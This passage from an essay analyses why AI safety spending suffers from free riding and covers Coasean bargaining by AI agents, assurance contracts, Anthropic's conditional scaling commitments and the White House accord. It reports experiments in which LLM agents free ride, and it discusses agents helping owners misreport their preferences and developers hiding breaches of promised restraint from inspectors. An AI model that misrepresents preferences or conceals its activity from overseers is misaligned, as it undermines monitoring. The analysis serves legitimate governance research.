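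Some safety research also speeds up AI capabilities, which makes the spending figures harder to interpret. Gan notes that an outside observer may struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so a safety budget can make protection look greater than it is. The best level of spending may also be lower than the simple test suggests. Suppose a $1 billion project lowers the chance of catastrophe by four in ten million but also speeds up development, which raises the chance by two in ten million. The net reduction is two in ten million, below the three in ten million needed to break even. This objection does not apply to safety work that adds little to capabilities, such as incident response.

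## Whether AI agents could bargain their way out of free riding

The ten stakeholders in the earlier example would all gain from a deal in which each paid more for safety, yet they do not make one. Defenders of markets argue that this is because deals among many parties have always cost too much to arrange, and that AI agents may soon make them cheap to arrange.

### Coase's argument and Krier's agents

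The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain cheaply will settle externalities themselves. Suppose a factory would earn an extra $3 million by polluting more, and the pollution would do its neighbours $2 million of harm. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory can buy their consent for $2.5 million and both sides gain. If the harm is $4 million, the factory can't profitably buy their consent and the air stays clean. If the factory has the right to pollute, the neighbours will pay it not to pollute more only if clean air is worth more to them than the extra pollution is to the factory. Whoever holds the right, the extra pollution occurs only when the factory gains more from it than the neighbours lose.

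This became known as the Coase theorem, although Medema (2020) points out that economists disagree about what it assumes and claims. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, list five conditions: perfect property rights, perfectly enforceable contracts, zero transaction costs, preferences that everyone knows, and rational parties. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement.

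Krier proposes to reduce these costs by having people's AI agents negotiate for them. A delivery truck's agent, for instance, would see a "clean air fee" for entering the street where the child with asthma lives, and would either pay it or choose another route. *The Coasean Singularity?* also predicts that AI agents will cut transaction costs sharply, as does Obadia (2026), who writes for the British research agency ARIA.

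In Krier's most ambitious example, a factory wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. The residents' agents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting the pollution. Krier says this solves the residents' collective action problem.

One resident might still demand an absurd sum. For a similar dispute between homeowners and a property developer, Krier suggests a voluntary bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. All members receive the same price, so asking for too much may prevent a deal and can benefit only the member whose entry sets the price.

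Krier adds two rules to deter holdouts. Members who repeatedly make extreme demands lose voting weight or pay a regular charge based on the price they claim, so someone who values a house at $10 million to block a project pays tax on $10 million. A coalition that vetoes a project must compensate the people who would have benefited from it.

The guardrails would discourage exaggeration, but a homeowner who dislikes them can refuse to join the club unless the law makes membership compulsory. They are also poorly suited to funding safety. Samuelson observed that people are tempted to understate what a public good is worth to them, and a charge based on the stated value would give them another reason to do so.

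### Who has to pay whom

Bargaining needs a default, such as a right to pollute or a right to clean air. Krier writes that bargaining works under either default, but that the default changes who ends up richer. Krier also accepts that the default can affect the outcome, because poor people may sell their rights cheaply and people demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

In a large group, who holds the right by default also determines whether anyone has a reason to join a coalition. Suppose the extra pollution is worth $3 million to the factory and does $400 of harm to each of the 10,000 residents. If the residents hold the right, the factory needs their consent and they lose nothing by forming a coalition. If the factory holds the right, the residents must raise at least $3 million, or $300 each, to prevent the pollution. Each resident who pays then gains $100. A loyal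 agent would advise its owner to stay out, because a resident who doesn't pay while the others do gains $400, and the other 9,999 need to pay only three cents more each.

AI safety mostly resembles this second case. Where no law forbids a risky training run, a developer can go ahead, so the people at risk would have to pay the developer to hold back. Giving everyone a right to refuse the risk would replace free riding with holdouts, since a single person could block a project that benefited everyone else. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) shows more generally that whether voluntary bargaining over public goods succeeds depends closely on how the law assigns rights.

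### Why cheap bargaining does not make anyone join

The usual argument for the Coase theorem assumes that everyone is already taking part in the bargaining. *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 2000) adds an earlier stage in which each person decides alone whether to take part. Only those who join then bargain, and they bargain efficiently.

Suppose six firms could build a shared system for monitoring AI agents. The system would cost $100 million and save each firm $40 million, whether or not that firm helped pay for it. The firms that join split the cost equally, and they build the system only if it is worthwhile for them.

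| Firms that join | Gain to each firm that joins | Gain to each firm that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | nothing | nothing |
| Three | $6.7 million | $40 million |
| Four | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five | $20 million | $40 million |
| Six | $23.3 million | none stay out |

If all six firms join, any one of them can do better by leaving, because the other five will still build the system. The same is true with five or four members. With only three, the system won't be built if any of them leaves, so all three stay. Three firms may therefore pay for a system that serves all six, but each firm would rather be one of the three that don't pay.

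Easy bargaining does not determine which firms will join, because firms decide whether to join before the bargaining starts. If they cannot coordinate and each joins with the same probability, that probability is about 20 percent in equilibrium. The chance that enough firms join to build a system worth $240 million in total is then only 9 percent.

Dixit and Olson's model has outcomes that range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs can prevent the efficient one. In the six-firm example, if the firms choose in the same uncoordinated way, none joins the talks when taking part costs each more than about $300,000. AI agents could eliminate that cost, which would raise the chance of success from zero to 9 percent.

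The problem is worse in the earlier example of ten equal stakeholders. If all ten agree to spend the ideal $7.8 billion, each bears $980 million, including its payment and its share of the remaining expected loss. If one stays out, the other nine will agree to spend $7.6 billion, and the outsider bears only $220 million. Members of smaller coalitions, even those with only two members, also gain by leaving. No coalition lasts, so total spending falls back to the $3.2 billion that one stakeholder would spend alone.

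Defenders of the Coase theorem can object that a public good violates one of its conditions, because nobody has the right to exclude others. They can also point out that some of Dixit and Olson's equilibria are efficient, so sensible parties might reach one. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) answer both objections by considering a good whose owners can exclude others.

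Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and share the gain, each is better off by 8. But suppose one family refuses to take part until the other has bought a cable, and then negotiates for access. If they split the value of access equally, the buyer gains 4 from the good cable and 5 from the poor one, so it buys the poor one. The family that waited gains 10, more than the 8 it would gain by joining. Waiting is therefore better if the other family will buy anyway, so the efficient purchase is not an equilibrium.

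A members-only suite of AI safety tests could have the same problem if developers expect to buy access cheaply once it exists. The result holds only if a party can ignore all offers until the others have invested. An AI agent might make this easier, because its owner could set it to reject every early offer.

Okada has tried to support the theorem with a bargaining game in which the players renegotiate any contract that does not include everyone. This seems less promising for published safety research, because people who stayed out of the contract already have the results and there may be nothing left to renegotiate.

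### Why large groups say no

Even if everyone joins the negotiation, they may not reveal what an agreement is worth to them. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement. Each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose from a yes, and knowing one person's value doesn't help predict another's. Under very mild conditions, the chance that the group reaches an efficient yes approaches zero as the group grows.

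To illustrate with different numbers, suppose each firm values a safety project at either $10 million or nothing, with equal probability, and only that firm knows which. The project costs $4 million per firm in the group. Any funding scheme must cover its costs on average and must not leave any firm expecting to lose by agreeing to it.

| Number of firms | Chance that the project is worth its cost | Highest chance that a voluntary scheme can fund it |
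|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 83% | 24% |
| 100 | 98% | less than 0.01% |

Firms that value the project at nothing will pay nothing, so the other firms have to cover the whole cost, usually about $8 million each. But any of those other firms could avoid paying by claiming that the project is worth nothing to it, and it would lose out only if its claim stopped the project. In a group of 100, one firm's claim rarely decides whether the project goes ahead, so the scheme can't charge much without giving firms a reason to lie.

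The assumption of independent values is probably too strong for AI catastrophe. How much each party values safety depends partly on how dangerous AI is, and that danger is common to all of them. A scheme could in theory compare the values parties report and penalise reports that did not fit the rest. This would be less useful for finding out how much each party cares about strangers or dislikes risk.

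### What better agents could change

AI agents could find the people affected by a decision, draft a contract suited to their circumstances and check whether the parties keep to it. They could also reduce the costs that parties must pay before talks begin. *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (Anderlini and Felli, 2001) shows that such costs can block an efficient deal, and that negotiating over who should pay them only creates new upfront costs.

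Enforcement may be harder to automate than Krier hopes. Krier suggests automated escrow, in which software holds the money until the parties have met their obligations, along with reputation systems and courts as a backstop. One reader commenting on the essay at the Cosmos Institute worried that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system. Another thought that if bargaining became easier, there would be so much more of it that new bottlenecks would appear.

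But agents would not remove the gain from staying out of an agreement. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce demand for one another's products. Even if negotiation cost nothing, each firm would do better by breaking an agreement to automate less. The paper adds that Coase acknowledged private bargaining breaks down in large groups.

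Agents might make it harder for people to understate how much they value safety. An agent that had learned its owner's preferences could in principle prove them to others, and Krier suggests cryptographic tools for sharing preferences without exposing personal data. But Krier also relies on competition to make agents loyal. If owners can save money by understating how much they value safety, competition will favour agents that help them do it. Preventing this would probably mean requiring everyone to use agents that report truthfully, which would bring back the central authority that Krier wants to avoid.

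### How AI agents behave in these games

In a public goods game, players put tokens into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among them. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran this game with seven AI agents for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the pot grew by 60 percent. If all seven shared one pot, each contributed token earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

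In each round, the agents also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without this option. The agents could not talk to one another, and their instructions gave them no goal. In the table, agents count as free riding if they contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Trained to reason at length | Average contribution out of 20 | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
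| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the experiment the game was based on contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The reasoning models gave less than the other models, and some of them often free rode. But o3-mini gave more on average when it reasoned longer, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

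The difference seems to have disappeared in newer models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four games, one of them a three-player public goods game. When they played each game only once, the recent models nearly always made the selfish choice, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, free rode about 80 percent of the time in the public goods game, although it had never done so in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues.

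The instructions may explain much of this change. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, and their basic games had no later rounds in which others could respond. An agent that bargains for its owner would probably have similar instructions.

The same study also provides the best evidence for Krier's side. When each player could propose a contract with payments that depended on everyone's actions, and all players voted on the proposals, they achieved 80 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7 percent without such an arrangement. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as free riding for each player, whatever the others did. With a reputation system, players achieved only 23 to 32 percent of the possible gain, depending on how much of each other's history they were shown.

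AI agents can write and accept contracts that prevent free riding in small groups. But the games that showed this had two or three players, all of whom could vote on the contract and knew one another's payoffs. Funding AI safety would involve many more parties, who could decline to take part or hide how much they value safety. Their stakes would also differ widely, and *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) finds that agents negotiating their own contracts perform poorly in asymmetric settings.

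In common-resource games, players take from a shared stock instead of adding to it. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses a version in which four players can each take up to 30 tokens, and every token loses value as the total taken rises. Selfish players take about 18.4 tokens each and earn 8.5 points, but they would earn 13.2 if they took 11.5 each. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe an earlier study, GovSim, in which smaller models consistently used up the shared resource.

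Drawing conclusions about real markets from any of these games is risky. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a ten-round public goods game with four players. In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do, but none matched people's contributions at the end. In a different game, listing the same two actions in the opposite order changed one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points.

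### Catastrophes and the power to tax

Krier thinks the state should prevent catastrophes, perhaps with some help from AI agents, because bargaining cannot. Someone who intends to release a pathogen will not negotiate, and no payment would make it acceptable for one person to be able to threaten civilisation.

This is a large concession, but Krier's examples are weapons and deliberate attacks, which a government can ban. It is harder to write a ban that makes a lawful AI company spend the right amount on monitoring or research. Voluntary funding through AI agents, which Krier hopes for, would still face the free-rider problem.

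Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers a future society of a million people who each value a dollar spent on their own projects as much as $1,000 spent on something everyone wants, such as a lower risk of extinction. Acting alone, they all spend their money on their own projects. If they all agree to move a dollar to the shared good, each gives up $1 and gets $1 million of shared spending, which they value as much as $1,000 spent on their own projects. But each person would do slightly better if everyone else contributed and they did not.

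Spreading wealth and power widely increases what people could gain from cooperating, but does not make them cooperate. It can even reduce spending on shared goods. If private spending becomes less valuable as people do more of it, many people who cannot coordinate will spend less on the shared good than a single ruler with the same total wealth, because the ruler runs out of worthwhile private purchases sooner.

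Forethought concludes that power should be widely distributed under a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. It had hoped that superintelligent AI would make voluntary contracts sufficient by lowering transaction costs and making promises credible, but found free riding surprisingly hard to escape. People might even change their values to stop wanting the shared good, so that nobody would expect them to pay for it.

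Under taxation, a minority may have to pay for things it does not want while the things it does want go unfunded. Forethought is also unsure how people will value shared goods in the future. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, regardless of how much good the money does. If that continues, people who coordinate will give no more than they would have given separately.

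## Assurance contracts for shared safety work and restraint

Voluntary agreements to pay for safety break down because a party that stays out still gets the benefit. An assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others pledge too, addresses part of this problem. Crowdfunding websites work this way when they collect pledges until a deadline and charge nobody if the total falls short of the target.

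### Pledges that depend on one another

Suppose ten companies that deploy AI agents could share a suite of safety tests. The suite costs $90,000 and would be worth $15,000 to each company, including any that did not pay. An organiser asks each company for $9,000.

If the organiser collected the money upfront and gave no refunds, a deployer could lose $9,000 because one of the others refused to pay. Under an assurance contract, the organiser takes the money only if all ten sign, so no deployer risks paying while others do not. Each gains $6,000 if the drive succeeds and loses nothing if it fails.

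The drive may still fail, because a deployer that expects somebody else to refuse gains nothing by signing. If all ten expect a refusal, nobody signs and the expectation proves correct. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, show that a plain assurance contract has equilibria in which the project is never funded and others in which it can succeed.

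The contract also does not remove the temptation to free-ride when it requires fewer signatures than there are deployers, because each deployer can hope that enough others will sign.

### Tabarrok's refund bonus

In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that if a fundraising drive fails, the people who pledged should get their money back plus a bonus. He called this a dominant assurance contract because, under the right conditions, pledging is the best choice whatever anyone else does.

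Suppose the organiser of the test suite offers each signer $1,000 if the drive fails. One deployer's gains are then as follows.

| Choice | All nine others pledge | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge without a bonus | $6,000 | nothing |
| Pledge with a $1,000 bonus | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | nothing | nothing |

With the bonus, pledging is better than refusing in both columns. All ten deployers can work this out, so all ten pledge, the organiser builds the suite and nobody collects a bonus. In theory, a bonus of one dollar would be enough. Cason and colleagues compare the bonus to deposit insurance, which prevents bank runs by promising payments that the insurer never has to make.

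Tabarrok argues in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* that refund bonuses challenge Samuelson's pessimism about supplying public goods through markets, though he claims only that they can produce some types of public goods. Cason and colleagues note that his 1998 result applies when contributors are alike and every contribution is necessary.

The first condition matters because one deployer with less to gain can make the whole drive fail. If one of the ten values the suite at only $5,000, it would lose $4,000 by helping the drive succeed, so it refuses to sign. The drive then fails and the organiser owes the other nine $9,000, even though the suite would have been worth $140,000 to the group and cost $90,000. The organiser could offer the reluctant deployer a lower price, but then every deployer would have a reason to pretend to be reluctant. Mailath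 and Postlewaite found the same difficulty in large groups.

### When ten of twelve are enough

An organiser can protect the drive against a refusal by inviting more deployers than it needs. Suppose twelve deployers each value the suite at $15,000, and any ten pledges are enough. If the drive succeeds, everyone who pledged pays $9,000.

| Number of the other eleven that pledge | Gain from pledging | Gain from refusing |
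|---|---|---|
| Eight or fewer | $1,000 | nothing |
| Nine | $6,000 | nothing |
| Ten or eleven | $6,000 | $15,000 |

Free riding is now worthwhile for a deployer that expects at least ten others to sign. If deployers could agree on who signs, exactly ten would sign and the other two would get the suite for nothing. The bonus still rules out an equilibrium in which the drive is sure to fail, because any deployer that was refusing could sign and collect at least $1,000. But it does not determine which two free ride, and all twelve would like to.

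If the deployers cannot coordinate and are all equally likely to sign, each signs with a probability of about 77 percent in equilibrium, and the drive succeeds 45 percent of the time. Without the bonus, it would succeed 33 percent of the time. Raising the bonus to $5,000 would increase the success rate to 62 percent, but the amount the organiser could expect to pay in bonuses per drive would rise from $4,500 to about $16,000.

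Requiring all twelve deployers to sign would end the free riding, and each would need to pay only $7,500. But it would also let any one of them stop the project.

### What happened in the laboratory

Cason and colleagues report data from 280 undergraduates at Purdue University. The students worked in groups of ten and had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars, worth $6 in real money, for each project. Each student privately learned how much a project would be worth to them, a random amount between 20 and 100. They could contribute as often as they liked, and everyone could see the running total. If a project reached its target, all ten students received their value from it, whether or not they had contributed.

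The main experiment compared a plain assurance contract with two versions that added a bonus. In one, a student whose project failed got back their contribution plus 20 percent. In the other, the 20 percent bonus applied only to money pledged in the first minute.

| Result | No bonus | Bonus at any time | Bonus in the first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | 170 | 220 | 230 |
| Reached the target | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
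| Failed, so that bonuses were due | none due | 39.5% | 33.0% |
| Average shortfall in failed campaigns | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonus cost over all campaigns | none | 21.4 | 12.8 |

The early bonus raised the success rate by 23.5 percentage points, a relative increase of more than half. The difference in success between the two bonus designs could easily be due to chance, but the early bonus clearly cost less. When a campaign failed, the organiser owed about 39 experimental dollars (13 percent of the target) under the early bonus and 54 (18 percent) under the other design.

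In theory, an organiser with a worthwhile project should never have to pay the bonuses. Every project in the experiment was worthwhile, since the lowest combined value was 469 against a target of 300, but bonuses came due in at least a third of the campaigns that offered them. Part of the reason is that a project could reach its target without every student contributing. The students were therefore more like the twelve deployers than the ten, and many waited to see whether others would pay.

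Students waited longest when the bonus applied throughout. Cason and colleagues identified when a single student could profitably have closed the remaining gap. With the bonus available at any time, half of the campaigns that reached this point did so only in about the last ten seconds, which left little time to settle who would pay. With the early bonus, the median was 58 seconds. Students also kept contributing in the second minute, when contributions no longer earned a bonus. They seemed to take a strong start as a sign that others would contribute too.

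Some of the difference between treatments may have arisen because each group always chose between two projects with different bonus rules, and a project with a bonus could draw money away from one without. Cason and colleagues controlled for the other project's features and found that these usually made no significant difference. The success rate also fell by just under one percentage point per round in all three treatments as the students gained experience.

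These results are encouraging for a shared test suite, where a known sum of money buys a known product. They are less informative about safety research, because the students knew exactly what a project was worth to them, while the value of safety research depends on how dangerous AI is, which nobody knows. Cason and colleagues suggest further experiments in which projects have a shared but uncertain value, and field trials in which organisers choose whether to offer a bonus. They expect a bonus might help donors recognise good projects, because promising one is riskier for an organiser whose project is likely to fail.

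### Anthropic's conditional commitments

An assurance contract might seem ideal for restraint that a single holdout can undo, because every signature is necessary and so no developer can free ride on the others' delay. No group of AI developers has publicly signed such a contract, but one company has made promises that depend on what its competitors do.

The promises are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and was still current when the company updated the policy's web page on December 2. They cover three situations.

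| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
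| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it for a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if the models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as they otherwise would, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that suggests progress will speed up further.

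Only the promise to match careful competitors works like an assurance contract. The promise to slow down when in the lead requires no cooperation, because by definition no rival is close enough to take advantage of the delay.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival cannot show that its model is safe. Appendix A does not require Anthropic to delay, because Anthropic has no significant lead and not all of its competitors are careful. But market pressure is strongest in this situation, and Anthropic would lose the most by delaying.

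Appendix A could help careful developers stay careful, but it gives careless ones no way to improve together, even if every developer made the same promises. If three evenly matched developers all had weak safeguards, none would have the evidence about the other two that would oblige it to improve. An assurance contract at least gives everyone a document to sign and a deadline for signing it.

### Who decides whether the conditions are met

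Anthropic judges the evidence itself. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to do about development. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation in Appendix A applies and will have to use its best judgment.

If a risk report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, Anthropic must show the fuller version to at least one external reviewer with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. But the reviewer cannot order a delay, and a competitor that slowed down because it relied on Anthropic's promise would have no claim against the company.

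Two statements by Anthropic in November 2026 show how much room for judgment there is. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the automated research threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it said in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. The distinction still affects what Anthropic has to do, because Appendix A depends on whether a model is highly capable.

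In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But it differed from the company in thinking that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had access to extensive private data, so better information alone may not settle such disagreements.

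Anthropic also controls the definition of the threshold, which it revised in April and again in July. The July version makes clear that the threshold is not met if AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. This is sensible because the threshold is meant to detect self-accelerating research, and Anthropic published the change. Still, the organiser of a crowdfunding drive cannot change what counts as raising $90,000 partway through.

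If competitors do not reciprocate, Anthropic's promise to match them does not apply, and it falls back on the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do. If it concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report, but none of these duties requires Anthropic to stop.

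### The case for and against the February 2026 change

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the old promise to hold back unsafe models whatever competitors did. The collective-action argument for dropping that promise depends on how much activity a pause would shift to less careful companies. Suppose three developers each create a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, for a total of roughly 6 percent. If one stops and the others don't change, the total falls to roughly 4 percent. If customers and researchers move to the other two and raise the risk from each to 3 percent, the total returns to roughly 6 percent, and the developer that cared most about safety has lost its influence. If the risk from each rises only to 2.5 percent, the total is roughly 5 percent, so the pause still reduces risk. Anthropic does not estimate the size of this shift, and says that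 the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Longer laboratory trials were so slow that more powerful models were available before they finished. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The American government had also come to put more weight on competitiveness and growth. Finally, some of the strictest safeguards were beyond any one company. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

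Critics can answer that the unconditional promise achieved something a conditional one may not. By Anthropic's account, the original policy pushed the company to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. If competitors followed Anthropic in making a strict promise, they may also follow it in withdrawing one. The withdrawal may also damage trust, because a developer deciding whether to slow down in return for a rival's promise must consider whether the rival will rewrite that promise once it becomes burdensome.

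Anthropic replies that the alternative was worse. It could have kept the old promise in name by defining the higher levels of protection so loosely that it was easy to comply, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. This is a good answer on security against foreign governments, because a company cannot honestly promise what it cannot do. It is less convincing on delay, because a company can hold back a model without anyone's help, although it may find this too costly.

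CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that soon afterwards, on November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to improve protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) adds that the pause applies to the general release of new advanced models. So a developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety without a matching promise from its rivals. But six weeks is much shorter than the open-ended pause that the old policy could have required, and delaying a release is a smaller sacrifice than halting development.

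Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but describes a market mechanism that might encourage restraint. Job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice are asked to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says that after a few candidates do this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence. The effect is plausible for practices that talented people notice and that cost little to copy, but a company would have to lose an unusually large number of candidates for that to outweigh months of lost sales.

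### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a document in which the six companies made safety promises. The president's side called it "morally binding", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes four layers of control that each company promised. The company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team will make sure that the controls work and any problems get fixed. An independent auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and a committee of independent directors will oversee the whole arrangement.

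None of these duties depends on what the other companies do. The signatories declared that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is nearly the opposite of an assurance contract.

| Question | Test suite contract | Appendix A | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the duty apply? | When all ten have signed | When Anthropic thinks it has enough evidence about its rivals | Whatever the other companies do |
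| What does it involve? | Paying $9,000 | Delaying or improving safeguards | Controls, audits and board oversight |
| Who checks? | The organiser, who can count the money | Anthropic, with some outside review | Company staff, an outside auditor and the company's directors |
| What if another party fails to do its part? | Nobody pays | The duty may not apply | The duty remains |

Unconditional promises suit inexpensive precautions. An audit costs a large developer much less than a delay, so the developer has less to fear if a rival skips its audit. The accord contains no promise to slow down, although Free Press Journal reports that it came after technology leaders suggested doing so. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves".

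The external audit is the main safeguard against companies grading themselves too generously, and its value depends heavily on who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair. A company that chooses its own auditor can avoid strict ones, and an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

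### How much restraint is enough

The organiser of the test suite knows the suite needs $90,000, but no one knows how long developers would have to delay, or how many would have to take part, to make a catastrophe acceptably unlikely. Even the companies most interested in the subject are still working out what to measure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a policy framework on the speed of AI development, separate from its safeguards for particular models.

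Developers could pick a figure, such as a three-month delay by all five leading companies, but the contract works only if they believe the deal will collapse when one company refuses. Suppose the organiser in the original example might be able to build the test suite with nine pledges. A deployer that expects the other nine to sign gains $6,000 by joining them. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the organiser will go ahead without it, refusing is worth $7,500 on average. Pledging is better only if that chance is below 40 percent.

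The same doubt is probably stronger for restraint. If four developers are frightened enough to sign, a fifth may reasonably expect them to stay cautious even if it refuses. The fifth would then get most of the safety and a chance to overtake them.

### Hidden breaches and missing signatures

An organiser can see whether pledged money has arrived, but may not be able to tell whether a developer has kept a promise to delay a training run. The developer could continue the run in a private data centre or describe it as something else. Fudenberg and Koh found that the ability to hide progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

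A deposit would help if inspectors had a reasonable chance of catching a breach. If a developer would gain $2 billion by breaking its promise and inspectors had a 50 percent chance of noticing, the deposit would have to exceed $4 billion to make cheating unprofitable. With a 10 percent chance, it would have to exceed $20 billion, so better inspection is probably more practical than larger penalties.

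Amodei proposes evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. They would be better placed than an annual auditor to notice an undeclared training run, but competitors would still depend on what the evaluators are allowed to tell them. METR, for instance, had to give Anthropic the right to remove confidential information from its review, although METR kept the right to disclose that this had happened and whether it affected the conclusions.

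Some important developers may never sign. All six companies in the White House accord are American, and a contract that required every leading developer would also need Chinese companies, whose government would have to at least tolerate their participation. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining its export controls on advanced technology. That may be wise, but it means asking China for restraint while trying to slow its progress.

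A refund bonus gives a willing developer a reason to sign even if it doubts that others will, but it does little to persuade one that would rather win the race than join a shared delay. If the contract goes ahead without that developer, the others give up revenue while it catches up. Start-ups founded after the signing may also enter the race, and the contract would not bind them.

### Antitrust law

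Competition law is much less of an obstacle to the shared test suite than to a shared delay. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Congress eased the rules for joint research in 1984 and later for some work on technical standards. Courts must weigh the benefits of such projects against any harm to competition, and partners that notify the government face smaller damages if they lose a lawsuit. Deployers that paid for safety tests together, and remained free to sell what they liked, would probably face little legal risk.

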